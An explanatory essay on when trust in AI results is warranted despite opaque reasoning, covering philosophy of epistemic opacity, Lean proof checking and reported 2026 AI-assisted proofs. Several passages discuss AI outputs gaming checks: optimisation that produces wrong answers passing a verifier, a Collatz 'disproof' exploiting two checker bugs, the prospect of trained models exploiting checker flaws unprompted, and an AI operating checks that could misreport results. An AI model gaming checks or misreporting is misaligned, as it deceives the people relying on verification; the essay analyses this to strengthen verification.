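# Grounds for Trusting AI Systems That Exceed Human Comprehension

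## What it means for an AI's reasoning to be beyond human survey

Some AI systems reach their results by reasoning that no person could go through step by step. People must still decide whether to believe those results, and often whether to act on them. Philosophers of science faced this problem earlier with computer simulations, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their work.

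The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and sorting procedures keep about 100 of them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel describes how physicists there considered using deep learning for part of the sorting. A deep learning program acquires its behaviour by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings to fit data. The new procedures were faster than the old ones, but nobody could reconstruct why they kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare". The physicists still had to decide whether to use the new procedures, and any collisions discarded could not be recovered.

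Trust in a system is warranted when it rests on evidence or reasons that make the system's results likely to be right. A ground is the kind of evidence or reason on which that trust rests. People can trust a system without any ground, and they can fail to trust it despite good evidence. Creel mentions doctors who decline to use diagnostic aids that give no reasons, even when studies have found that the aids reduce error. For similar reasons, Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish a system's trustworthiness from people's trust in it, and both from what people then do.

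*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives two possible causes of warranted trust, intrinsic reasoning and extrinsic behaviour. In the first case, a person follows how the system gets from question to answer and finds the method sound. In the second, the person looks at evidence of how the system behaves, such as how often its earlier answers were right. When the reasoning is too long or too strange to follow, the person needs behavioural evidence or some substitute for following the reasoning.

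### Humphreys's definitions

Most later writers start from the definitions in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is right. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys's 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, had only the weaker notion. A ten-page proof is opaque in the weaker sense to someone who hasn't read it, and stops being opaque once they do. Humphreys argues that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans could reproduce them in practice.

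He calls the resulting problem the anthropocentric predicament: how can humans understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities? It arises in what he calls the hybrid scenario, where machines carry out part of the science but people still have to deal with it. (A completely automated science would be another matter, and he sets it aside.)

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, propose a common-sense reading of "impossible", on which the possible is whatever humans can do in finite time and space with finite minds. On a purely logical reading, hardly anything would be essentially opaque, because a person could check a trillion steps without contradiction. They also replace "knowing the relevant elements" with two more definite conditions. The person must have access to every step of the justification, and must be able to survey the steps, that is, to go through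 and check them. A machine may prevent access by discarding its intermediate results before anyone sees them, and even a complete log may be too long to survey.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, questions what Humphreys counts as a relevant step. A scientist may well know the outcome of every step if a simulation is divided into a few large stages, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek avoid this dilemma, since a human cannot check the whole process by hand however it is divided. He still thinks their notion of opacity is too narrow, and to show this he imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation and found it correct. Susan may still not understand how one step depends on earlier ones, and she may be unable to work out what would have happened if a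 step had gone differently. Beisbart instead defines a method as opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Both notions are useful, but for different questions. Susan has excellent grounds for trusting that this particular result is right, even though she doesn't understand the simulation. However, she cannot foresee where the simulation will go wrong under changed conditions, so she has to check everything again on the next run.

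### How much opacity, and to whom

Opacity probably comes in degrees. San Pedro (2020) defends this view at length in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and Humphreys had already allowed for "partially" and "fully" opaque processes in a footnote. Creel gives the idea more structure by separating three things a person might know about a program: which algorithm it carries out, how the code realises that algorithm, and what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. Someone can know one of these without the others. Climate modellers, for example, patch their programs with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation, and after enough patching, even people who can read the code find it hard to say which algorithm the program carries out.

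Humphreys wrote in 2004 that computational science must give up insisting on transparency, because the need for speed puts the steps out of human reach. Creel disagrees that speed is the obstacle, since even a trivial calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards. Creel concludes that where full transparency is impossible, scientists can still seek whichever partial kind serves their task, such as finding a fault.

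Researchers also disagree about where opacity comes from. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes it to developers who neglect good software engineering, not to human limits. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides low-level detail from people working at a higher level. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved.

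Trained networks seem to be opaque in a further way. Scientists choose a climate model's main variables to represent quantities such as temperature and humidity, but a trained network's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, generally have no such meaning. Anyone with the files can read every weight, and Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that these models are fully transparent in a strictly mathematical sense. Yet in general nobody can interpret the network's high-level logic, if it has one, in terms of the things the network makes predictions about. People may not know how training altered the network or what the network ended up having learned, and a perfect record of the training would fill only the first gap. Philosophers disagree about whether the second gap is peculiar to deep networks, since other learned models attract much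 the same complaint.

According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who try to make AI explainable treat opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, a by-product of their complexity. Humphreys defines it as a relation between a process and a person. His definition is more useful for questions of trust because it allows that a different person, or one with better tools, could understand more of the process.

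It also raises the question of whether the "person" could be a community. Much of science already depends on results that no single member of a team could vouch for. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this has been acceptable because each instrument or piece of work was understood by someone whom the others could hold responsible. An AI system that is opaque to the whole community doesn't meet that condition. Koskinen concludes that scientists can rely on such a system but cannot trust it, because trust in this sense requires an agent capable of betrayal. Warranted trust as defined above doesn't require a responsible agent, but Koskinen's worry still applies to it, because no colleague can explain the system's result when it looks odd.

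A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that human minds are also often opaque to each other in this sense, and sometimes to themselves. It suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of watching how it was produced. That seems right but incomplete, because scientists have spent a long time developing ways to cope with each other's opacity. Koskinen lists several, including training, peer review, and records detailed enough for another expert to check the work later. Whether anything comparable exists for AI systems is a question about the grounds for trusting them.

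### Four situations

Someone deciding whether to believe an AI's answer can face at least four kinds of opaque reasoning, which need different remedies.

Sometimes the reasoning is readable but too long to survey. Beisbart's running example is the British climate model HadCM3, which researchers used to predict that global sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A patient student could check any single piece of the arithmetic behind this figure, but nobody could check all of it by hand. The stock example from mathematics is the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which has more than a thousand configurations to examine. In such cases the reader lacks only time, so a trustworthy machine for checking steps would be enough.

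In other cases the reasoning is hidden but people can check the answer. For example, if a network sorts telescope images by whether they show a galaxy, an astronomer who doubts one of its classifications can look at the image. Duede holds that opacity makes no difference to knowledge when scientists can verify the outputs independently. This is surely correct for trusting the answer the astronomer checked, but the astronomer still learns nothing about the images nobody looked at.

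The problem is much worse when nobody can judge the answer itself. At the collider, for example, if a network discards a collision as uninteresting, no one will ever be able to find out that it was the one worth keeping. Duede argues more generally that a network's output is often itself a claim about the world, and that opacity is a real problem when the claim can be justified only by evaluating the process that produced it.

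Finally, the reasoning may use concepts that humans lack. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and it is unclear how anyone would recognise turbulence in it. Physicists at least have the concept of turbulence, so they know what to look for. People studying a learned system may be like readers who have the whole tape but have never heard of turbulence. Extra time would not help them much, nor would a guarantee that each line of the tape is correct. Humphreys treats how far humans could understand alien categories as an open philosophical challenge.

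A single AI system can put its user in any of these positions, depending on the task. If it proposes a solution to an equation, the user can substitute the solution to check it. If it produces a formal derivation of a million lines, the user could read any single line. If it recommends a policy whose effects nobody can separate from those of other events, the user may never learn whether the advice was good. So it is usually more helpful to ask whether people can trust a system for a particular kind of task than whether they can trust it in general.

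### Ordinary mistakes and optimisation against the check

Every ground for trust involves a check in a broad sense, which may be a program, an expert, a set of test questions or another AI system. Wrong answers can pass the check for two different reasons.

Ordinary mistakes arise independently of the checks meant to catch them. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from the Ariane 4, failed while converting a 64-bit number that was too large to fit into 16 bits. Durán thinks that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have exposed the fault. Other ordinary mistakes come from a method that doesn't suit the task, or from a change in the surroundings, as when a face-recognition program stops working because people put on masks.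 Because nobody selected these errors for their ability to escape notice, a check that catches 99 in 100 of them this year will probably catch about the same share next year, provided that the mix of errors stays the same.

Optimisation against the check is training or search that favours whatever passes a check, even if it is wrong. Durán's example of the husky and the wolf shows how this can happen without any intention to deceive. An image classifier learned to tell the two animals apart by the snow in the background. Training favours settings that give the right labels on the training pictures, so if the wolves in those pictures appear with snow and the huskies don't, a classifier that detects snow will pass.

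Training a system on the answers that pass a check can make passing much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a system is right half the time, and a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred. An answer that passes is then right with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 99%. Now suppose developers train the system on whatever passes. Afterwards it is still wrong half the time, but its wrong answers have changed so that the same check passes half of them. An answer that passes is now right with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 67%.

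Searching through many answers for one that passes a check can produce wrong answers that pass, even without further training. Suppose a system has no right answer to a question and makes 500 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes is about 99%, and the user may see only that one. A check's success rate against ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well it holds up against search. It matters more whether the system can produce wrong answers that pass, and how much search it takes to find one.

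People have proposed several grounds for trusting an AI system that don't require anyone to follow all of its reasoning. A proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from stated rules, can check proofs too long for anyone to read. Some problems have answers that are easy to check even if they were hard to find. Two AI systems can argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A system can write an explanation of its answer for people to assess, and researchers can read its stated reasoning or examine its inner workings. People can also count how often its past answers were right. Or they can rely on another AI system's assessment, but then they need some reason to trust that system.

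## Checking a proof that no one can read

People can have good reason to believe a theorem without following its proof if a reliable program has checked every step. Someone must first write the proof in a formal language that leaves no step implicit. But ordinary proofs are often full of gaps and unstated assumptions, and sometimes contain small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Other mathematicians catch errors by reading, which is difficult when a proof is very long. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees reviewed it for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales then set out to have a machine check the proof,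 which took until 2014.

### How a proof checker works

Many mathematicians now write and check formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type, roughly a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. To check the proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement.

Take the claim "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". A formal proof of it is a small function. Its input is any proof of "A and B", which consists of a proof of A followed by a proof of B, and it returns the same two parts in reverse order. The kernel, the small part of Lean that gives the final verdict on each step, goes through the function roughly like this:

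1. The input is a proof of "A and B", by assumption.
2. Its second part is therefore a proof of B, and its first part is a proof of A.
3. Putting the proof of B before the proof of A gives a proof of "B and A".
4. So the function turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A", as the statement requires.

If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the kernel would have found a proof of A where the rules require a proof of B, and rejected the function. A proof of a hard theorem may have many millions of steps, but each one has to follow from the same fixed rules.

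Almost nobody writes proofs at this level of detail. Authors write in a more convenient shorthand, which a part of Lean much larger than the kernel expands into the full proof and passes to the kernel. A mistake in this larger part cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever comes out. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), lecture notes from MIT, describes this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". Nobody needs to trust the author either, because a proof's validity depends only on its steps. A valid proof can come from a dishonest person or from a neural network that nobody understands.

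A proof also depends on the axioms it starts from. Lean's three standard axioms are ordinary mathematical assumptions. One, for example, allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. However, an author can add other axioms, including false ones, or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends having Lean print every axiom a theorem depends on.

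The check can be trusted only if a small set of things, called the trusted base, is right. Lean's logic must be consistent, and the kernel must apply the logic's rules correctly. The compiler and the hardware must run the kernel correctly. The formal statement must express the theorem that people have in mind.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) start from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory stays consistent when one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes far beyond what most mathematics needs. They then prove that the two systems agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them.

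For some theorems, the logic only has to be consistent. The Riemann hypothesis, the subject of the proof below, is equivalent to the claim that a certain computation never finds a counterexample. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation would show this, and Lean could reproduce the calculation. A Lean proof of the hypothesis would then mean that Lean could prove both the hypothesis and its negation, which is impossible if the logic is consistent.

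### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero, and they govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it only as Lean code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The full proof object, exported for other checkers, takes up about 61.6 GB. A reader who spent ten seconds on each line, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years.

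Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such proof, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November, the developers and users of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, answered yes to all four. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

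Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge's theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. It requires every complex number s with zeta(s) = 0 to have real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no proper value there, but functions in Lean must have some value everywhere.

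A human has to read those few lines and the definition of the zeta function beneath them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on the formal statement some twenty months before Alpöge's release, along with a proof of a classical theorem about primes that uses the same theory. Known results would have been hard to prove from a badly wrong definition. The early date also means that neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the statement to suit their proof.

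The next question is whether Lean can compile all the code without errors. For very large proofs, this takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and he would not make any claims about the code until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and got the same export file.

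A library can compile and still prove something other than the advertised statement. To rule this out, community members wrote a "challenge" file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the challenge. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the Mathlib files used in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition there.

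What remains is whether the proof is valid or exploits some flaw in Lean. Compiling a library runs its author's code, which could in principle interfere with the kernel, so the final checks used the export, an inert file with nothing in it to run. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed these results on the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
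|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | the library, module by module | accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda, an independent checker in the language Rust | the full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, a checker with its own soundness proof | the full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another separate checker | the library, module by module | accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on steps |
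| Lean's own kernel | the full export | still running |
| older versions of con-leche and its sibling con-ron | the full export | declined, because they did not support one type in the proof |

By the next day the communities listed Lean's own kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate run at the University of Waterloo, in which Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, including con-ron, and all six accepted it after five hours. His run lacked the usual sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs had the same result. Many more people can also check the shorter proof. According to ITHome's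 *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, compiling the original takes 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool through which Claude operates a computer. Claude, which comes from the same company as the proof, issued the commands and could have misreported a result. This matters much less to someone who reruns a check than to a reader who relies only on their reports. Sutherland published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, and running con-leche takes only a few minutes and about 50 GB of memory.

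It wouldn't matter if Claude Code had tampered with the exported proof, because any file that a sound checker accepts as a proof of Mathlib's statement is a proof of it. A sceptic needs a trustworthy checker and a trustworthy challenge file, and Sutherland's challenge file has the same fingerprint as one that a separate project published. Most people won't rerun the check themselves and will rely on the likelihood that one of the many people who did would have reported a failure.

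The verification statement came from the two communities. It was endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) instead credits the verification to these two organisations, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* credits the FRO alone. The statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis, whereas Sutherland and Rubinstein also checked Alpöge's more general theorems.

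Some outlets reported that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that he was joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still reported the figure in December.

The newsletter Understanding AI made a more important simplification when it wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. The logic or the statement could also be at fault, although neither seems likely here. Simultaneous bugs are also less far-fetched than they sound, since someone had found two four months earlier and used both in one proof.

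### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, even though it had no gaps marked `sorry` and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

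*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes at length from an account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The flaw was a missing type check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data types that refer to themselves through another type. It allowed a proof of False, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a hole in Lean's logic. The checker nanoda performed the missing check but lacked a different one, and Kumar's proof combined the two unrelated flaws so neither program caught the invalid step.

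On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. A fix for nanoda had come out about a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean's kernel because its code for these types was ported from the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the exploit worked even with comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

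This incident is good evidence of what a search for flaws can find, but weak evidence of what AI systems do when simply asked for a proof. It should not be read as an AI system deciding to cheat. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean at the FRO, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request, and he dismisses the apparent cases as publicity stunts. Kumar thinks it is a coincidence that the nanoda flaw came to light just before his disproof, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report.

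Training AI systems on whatever proofs a checker accepts could lead them to exploit flaws in the checker without being asked to, since an exploit would earn the same reward as a real proof.

Other flaws turned up around the same time. Three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, so checking with comparator protected against it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, lists fixes for three more soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found. Breitner describes "a short spike" of such discoveries in 2026, after years with very few.

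### What more checkers add

Using several checkers gives excellent protection against accidental errors. If each of three checkers accepts an invalid proof by chance one time in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three will accept it one time in a billion.

Extra checkers help less against someone searching for flaws than against accidents. Suppose finding a usable flaw in one checker takes 1,000 hours of computing. Finding one in each of three then takes about 3,000 hours, plus the work of combining them in a single proof. Each extra checker divides the risk of an accident by 1,000 but adds only 1,000 hours to a deliberate attack. This assumes that the flaws exist and can be combined, which won't always be so, but shared code shortens the search, as with lean4lean's port.

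A published proof does not change, but checkers improve, so a later version may reject a proof that exploits flaws in a current one. The Collatz disproof, for example, depended on an old version of nanoda. Anyone who wants to rely on a machine-checked proof for years should therefore recheck it periodically with current checkers, including ones that did not exist when the proof was made.

Breitner's own response was that Lean needed verified checkers, which come with a proof that they never accept a false statement, and this led to con-leche. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche's soundness proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds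 to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

A verified checker such as con-leche protects much better against a determined search for flaws than another unverified checker would. If its soundness proof is right, its checking procedure has no flaw to find, and an attacker would have to look for faults in the surrounding software, such as the compiler or the library that handles large numbers.

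To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to recur in Rust's. The two programs share a design, so running both helps mainly because their compilers differ.

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. Claude wrote both con-leche and the soundness proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The same family of AI models thus helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wrote one of the main programs that checked it, and operated the computers for some of the checks. People can avoid this apparent circularity by checking the soundness proof with several kernels, since it is a formal proof. They need to do so only once for each version of con-leche. Someone who distrusts con-leche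 altogether still has the results from Lean's own kernel and nanoda on the Riemann hypothesis.

Sutherland told *Scientific American*, as Xataka reports, that the probability of something being amiss was "approximately zero". The checks support him, but the fact that the hypothesis was already widely believed is no extra evidence for the proof. A flaw that lets through a proof of False would let through a proof of any statement, true or false. The Collatz disproof aroused suspicion partly because of its conclusion, whereas a bogus proof of something everyone already believed might pass with less scrutiny.

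### The four-colour dispute

Philosophers began to argue about proofs that no one can read in the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer for a part of the proof that was too long for anyone to check by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He argued that mathematicians find proofs convincing because they can survey them, and nobody had surveyed this one. They did have good evidence that the computer had worked correctly, but it was empirical, like the evidence that a laboratory instrument is accurate. Accepting the theorem therefore meant accepting an experiment as part of a mathematical proof.

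To show what is odd about appealing to a computer in a proof, Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that the others can follow. Later he announces results too difficult for them, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. Tymoczko thought appeals to computers have the same form, except that people have real evidence that computers are reliable.

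Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless they have reason for doubt, and that this entitlement doesn't rest on experience. A person needs eyes to read a colleague's proof, but eyesight isn't part of the justification for the theorem. Burge extended this argument to computers, so on his view someone can know the four-colour theorem a priori, without relying on empirical evidence, even though a machine carried out much of the proof.

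This argument is harder to make for AI models. Appel and Haken understood the kind of reasoning that their program repeated very many times, but nobody understands a large neural network's reasoning in that way. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey accept that this opacity is an obstacle to getting mathematical knowledge from such networks, but argue that a proof checker removes the obstacle if it automates the way humans check proofs. On their account, a priori knowledge is then possible even if the network is entirely opaque and no human can survey the proof.

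Alpöge's proof fits their description closely. Claude resembles Simon, but the mathematicians who accepted the result did not have to take Claude's word for it, because they could run programs whose rules they understood.

It is harder to say whether they acquired a priori knowledge. Much of what they did in November 2026, such as comparing file fingerprints and rerunning programs on different machines, looks like the empirical work that Tymoczko described. Burge could answer that this work, like proofreading, removed particular doubts without supplying any of the justification. There were certainly doubts to remove after the Collatz incident. Warranted trust can rest on either a priori or empirical justification, so this disagreement matters little here.

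### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

De Toffoli and Duede think that even a sound check leaves out something important. For most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could learn those ideas and use them elsewhere. A proof also let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they could go through the proof themselves. Anyone with enough computer memory can rerun con-leche on Alpöge's proof, but they learn only whether it passes.

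How much this matters depends on why people wanted the theorem. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and for their purposes it is enough to know reliably that it is. But many mathematicians cared more about the ideas a proof would need. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to demand new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. In November the kernels could confirm that the proof was valid, but people still had to work out what was new in it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

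Even Alpöge said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He and his readers were in some ways like Susan, Beisbart's imaginary scientist who knows that every step of a simulation is correct without understanding how the steps hang together. (They had not even gone through the steps themselves.)

A shorter proof helps only up to a point. At ten seconds a line, someone could read the 76,000-line version in about 210 hours, but ten seconds is far too little time to understand a dense line of Lean. ITHome reports that no mathematician had read the short version from beginning to end when it came out.

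Several people have been writing explanations, mostly with the help of AI. Rubinstein's 265-page draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which depends on thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which the draft proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that had not yet had a full independent human review. These drafts give readers some understanding of the proof without its full guarantee, since the kernels checked the Lean code and not the English text. A mistake in an explanation would mislead anyone trying to learn from it, even though the theorem would still hold.

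AI systems may also build on the proof before people have understood it. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check showed that the new code compiled but depended on three additional axioms. According to Root.cz, someone still had to confirm that these axioms matched the published theorems they were meant to express.

Three days later Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note titled *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb reports that she drew on the original code, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide, and left out the computational detail to show the argument's central mechanism.

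## Making sure the statement proved is the one that was meant

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. A formal statement of what someone wants to prove or achieve is called a specification, so this is known as the specification problem. The specification for the Riemann hypothesis was a few lines long, and other people had written it well before the proof, but most goals are harder to write down.

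One wrong condition can make a theorem true but worthless. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone could state it formally as "for every number N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, such that p < q and q − p is at most 2." Suppose they write "p ≠ q" instead of "p < q", thinking only that the two primes must be different. Then take any two different primes above N and call the larger one p. Since q − p is negative, it is at most 2. The new statement therefore follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. A proof checker would correctly accept a short proof of it.

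Such mistakes are a bigger danger when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, and its developers keep whatever Lean accepts. The system will mostly fail to prove faithful versions of a hard conjecture but may prove a faulty version in seconds, so the developers end up collecting faulty versions. Checking the proofs for gaps won't reveal the faulty statements. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean proofs OpenAI published for ten long-open problems in August 2026 contained no `sorry` placeholders. That is evidence that the proofs are complete, but someone still has to compare each formal statement with the open problem.

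Meta tried to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and in spring 2026 it claimed about 45,000 verified definitions and theorems, but some of them did not match the statements in the books. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reactions of Lean users. Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurately formalised target statement in the book he examined. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what Lean's main library already contained. These comments are about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. But Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, mainly by asking other AI systems, and those checks evidently missed a great deal.

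A careful reader can miss a faulty statement even in short code. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which n is defined as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's operation for finding the least number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean accepts theorems about n as though n were 0. A reader has to know this convention to notice the problem.

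People can test a formal statement by deriving known results from it, as Loeffler and Stoll did with the definition of the zeta function. They can also look hard for an easy proof. If a famous conjecture can be proved in three lines, its formal statement is probably wrong.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched its first agents. The company's model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

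The written proof has 166 pages and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, noted soon afterwards that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the written proof in full. Mathematicians mostly believed the result anyway. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University attributed this consensus to the Lean code, which compiled as expected.

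The official problem has four versions, and a solution has to settle one of them. OpenAI's proof establishes versions C and D, which allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, published in *Scientific American*, Howlett reported that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said they had closed the loophole with a new AI-aided proof, according to Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*. Running more proof checkers could not have settled this dispute, because people were arguing about whether the solution answered the right question. Experts had worded the problem carefully, and anyone could inspect the wording for 26 years, yet it still allowed the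 disputed solution.

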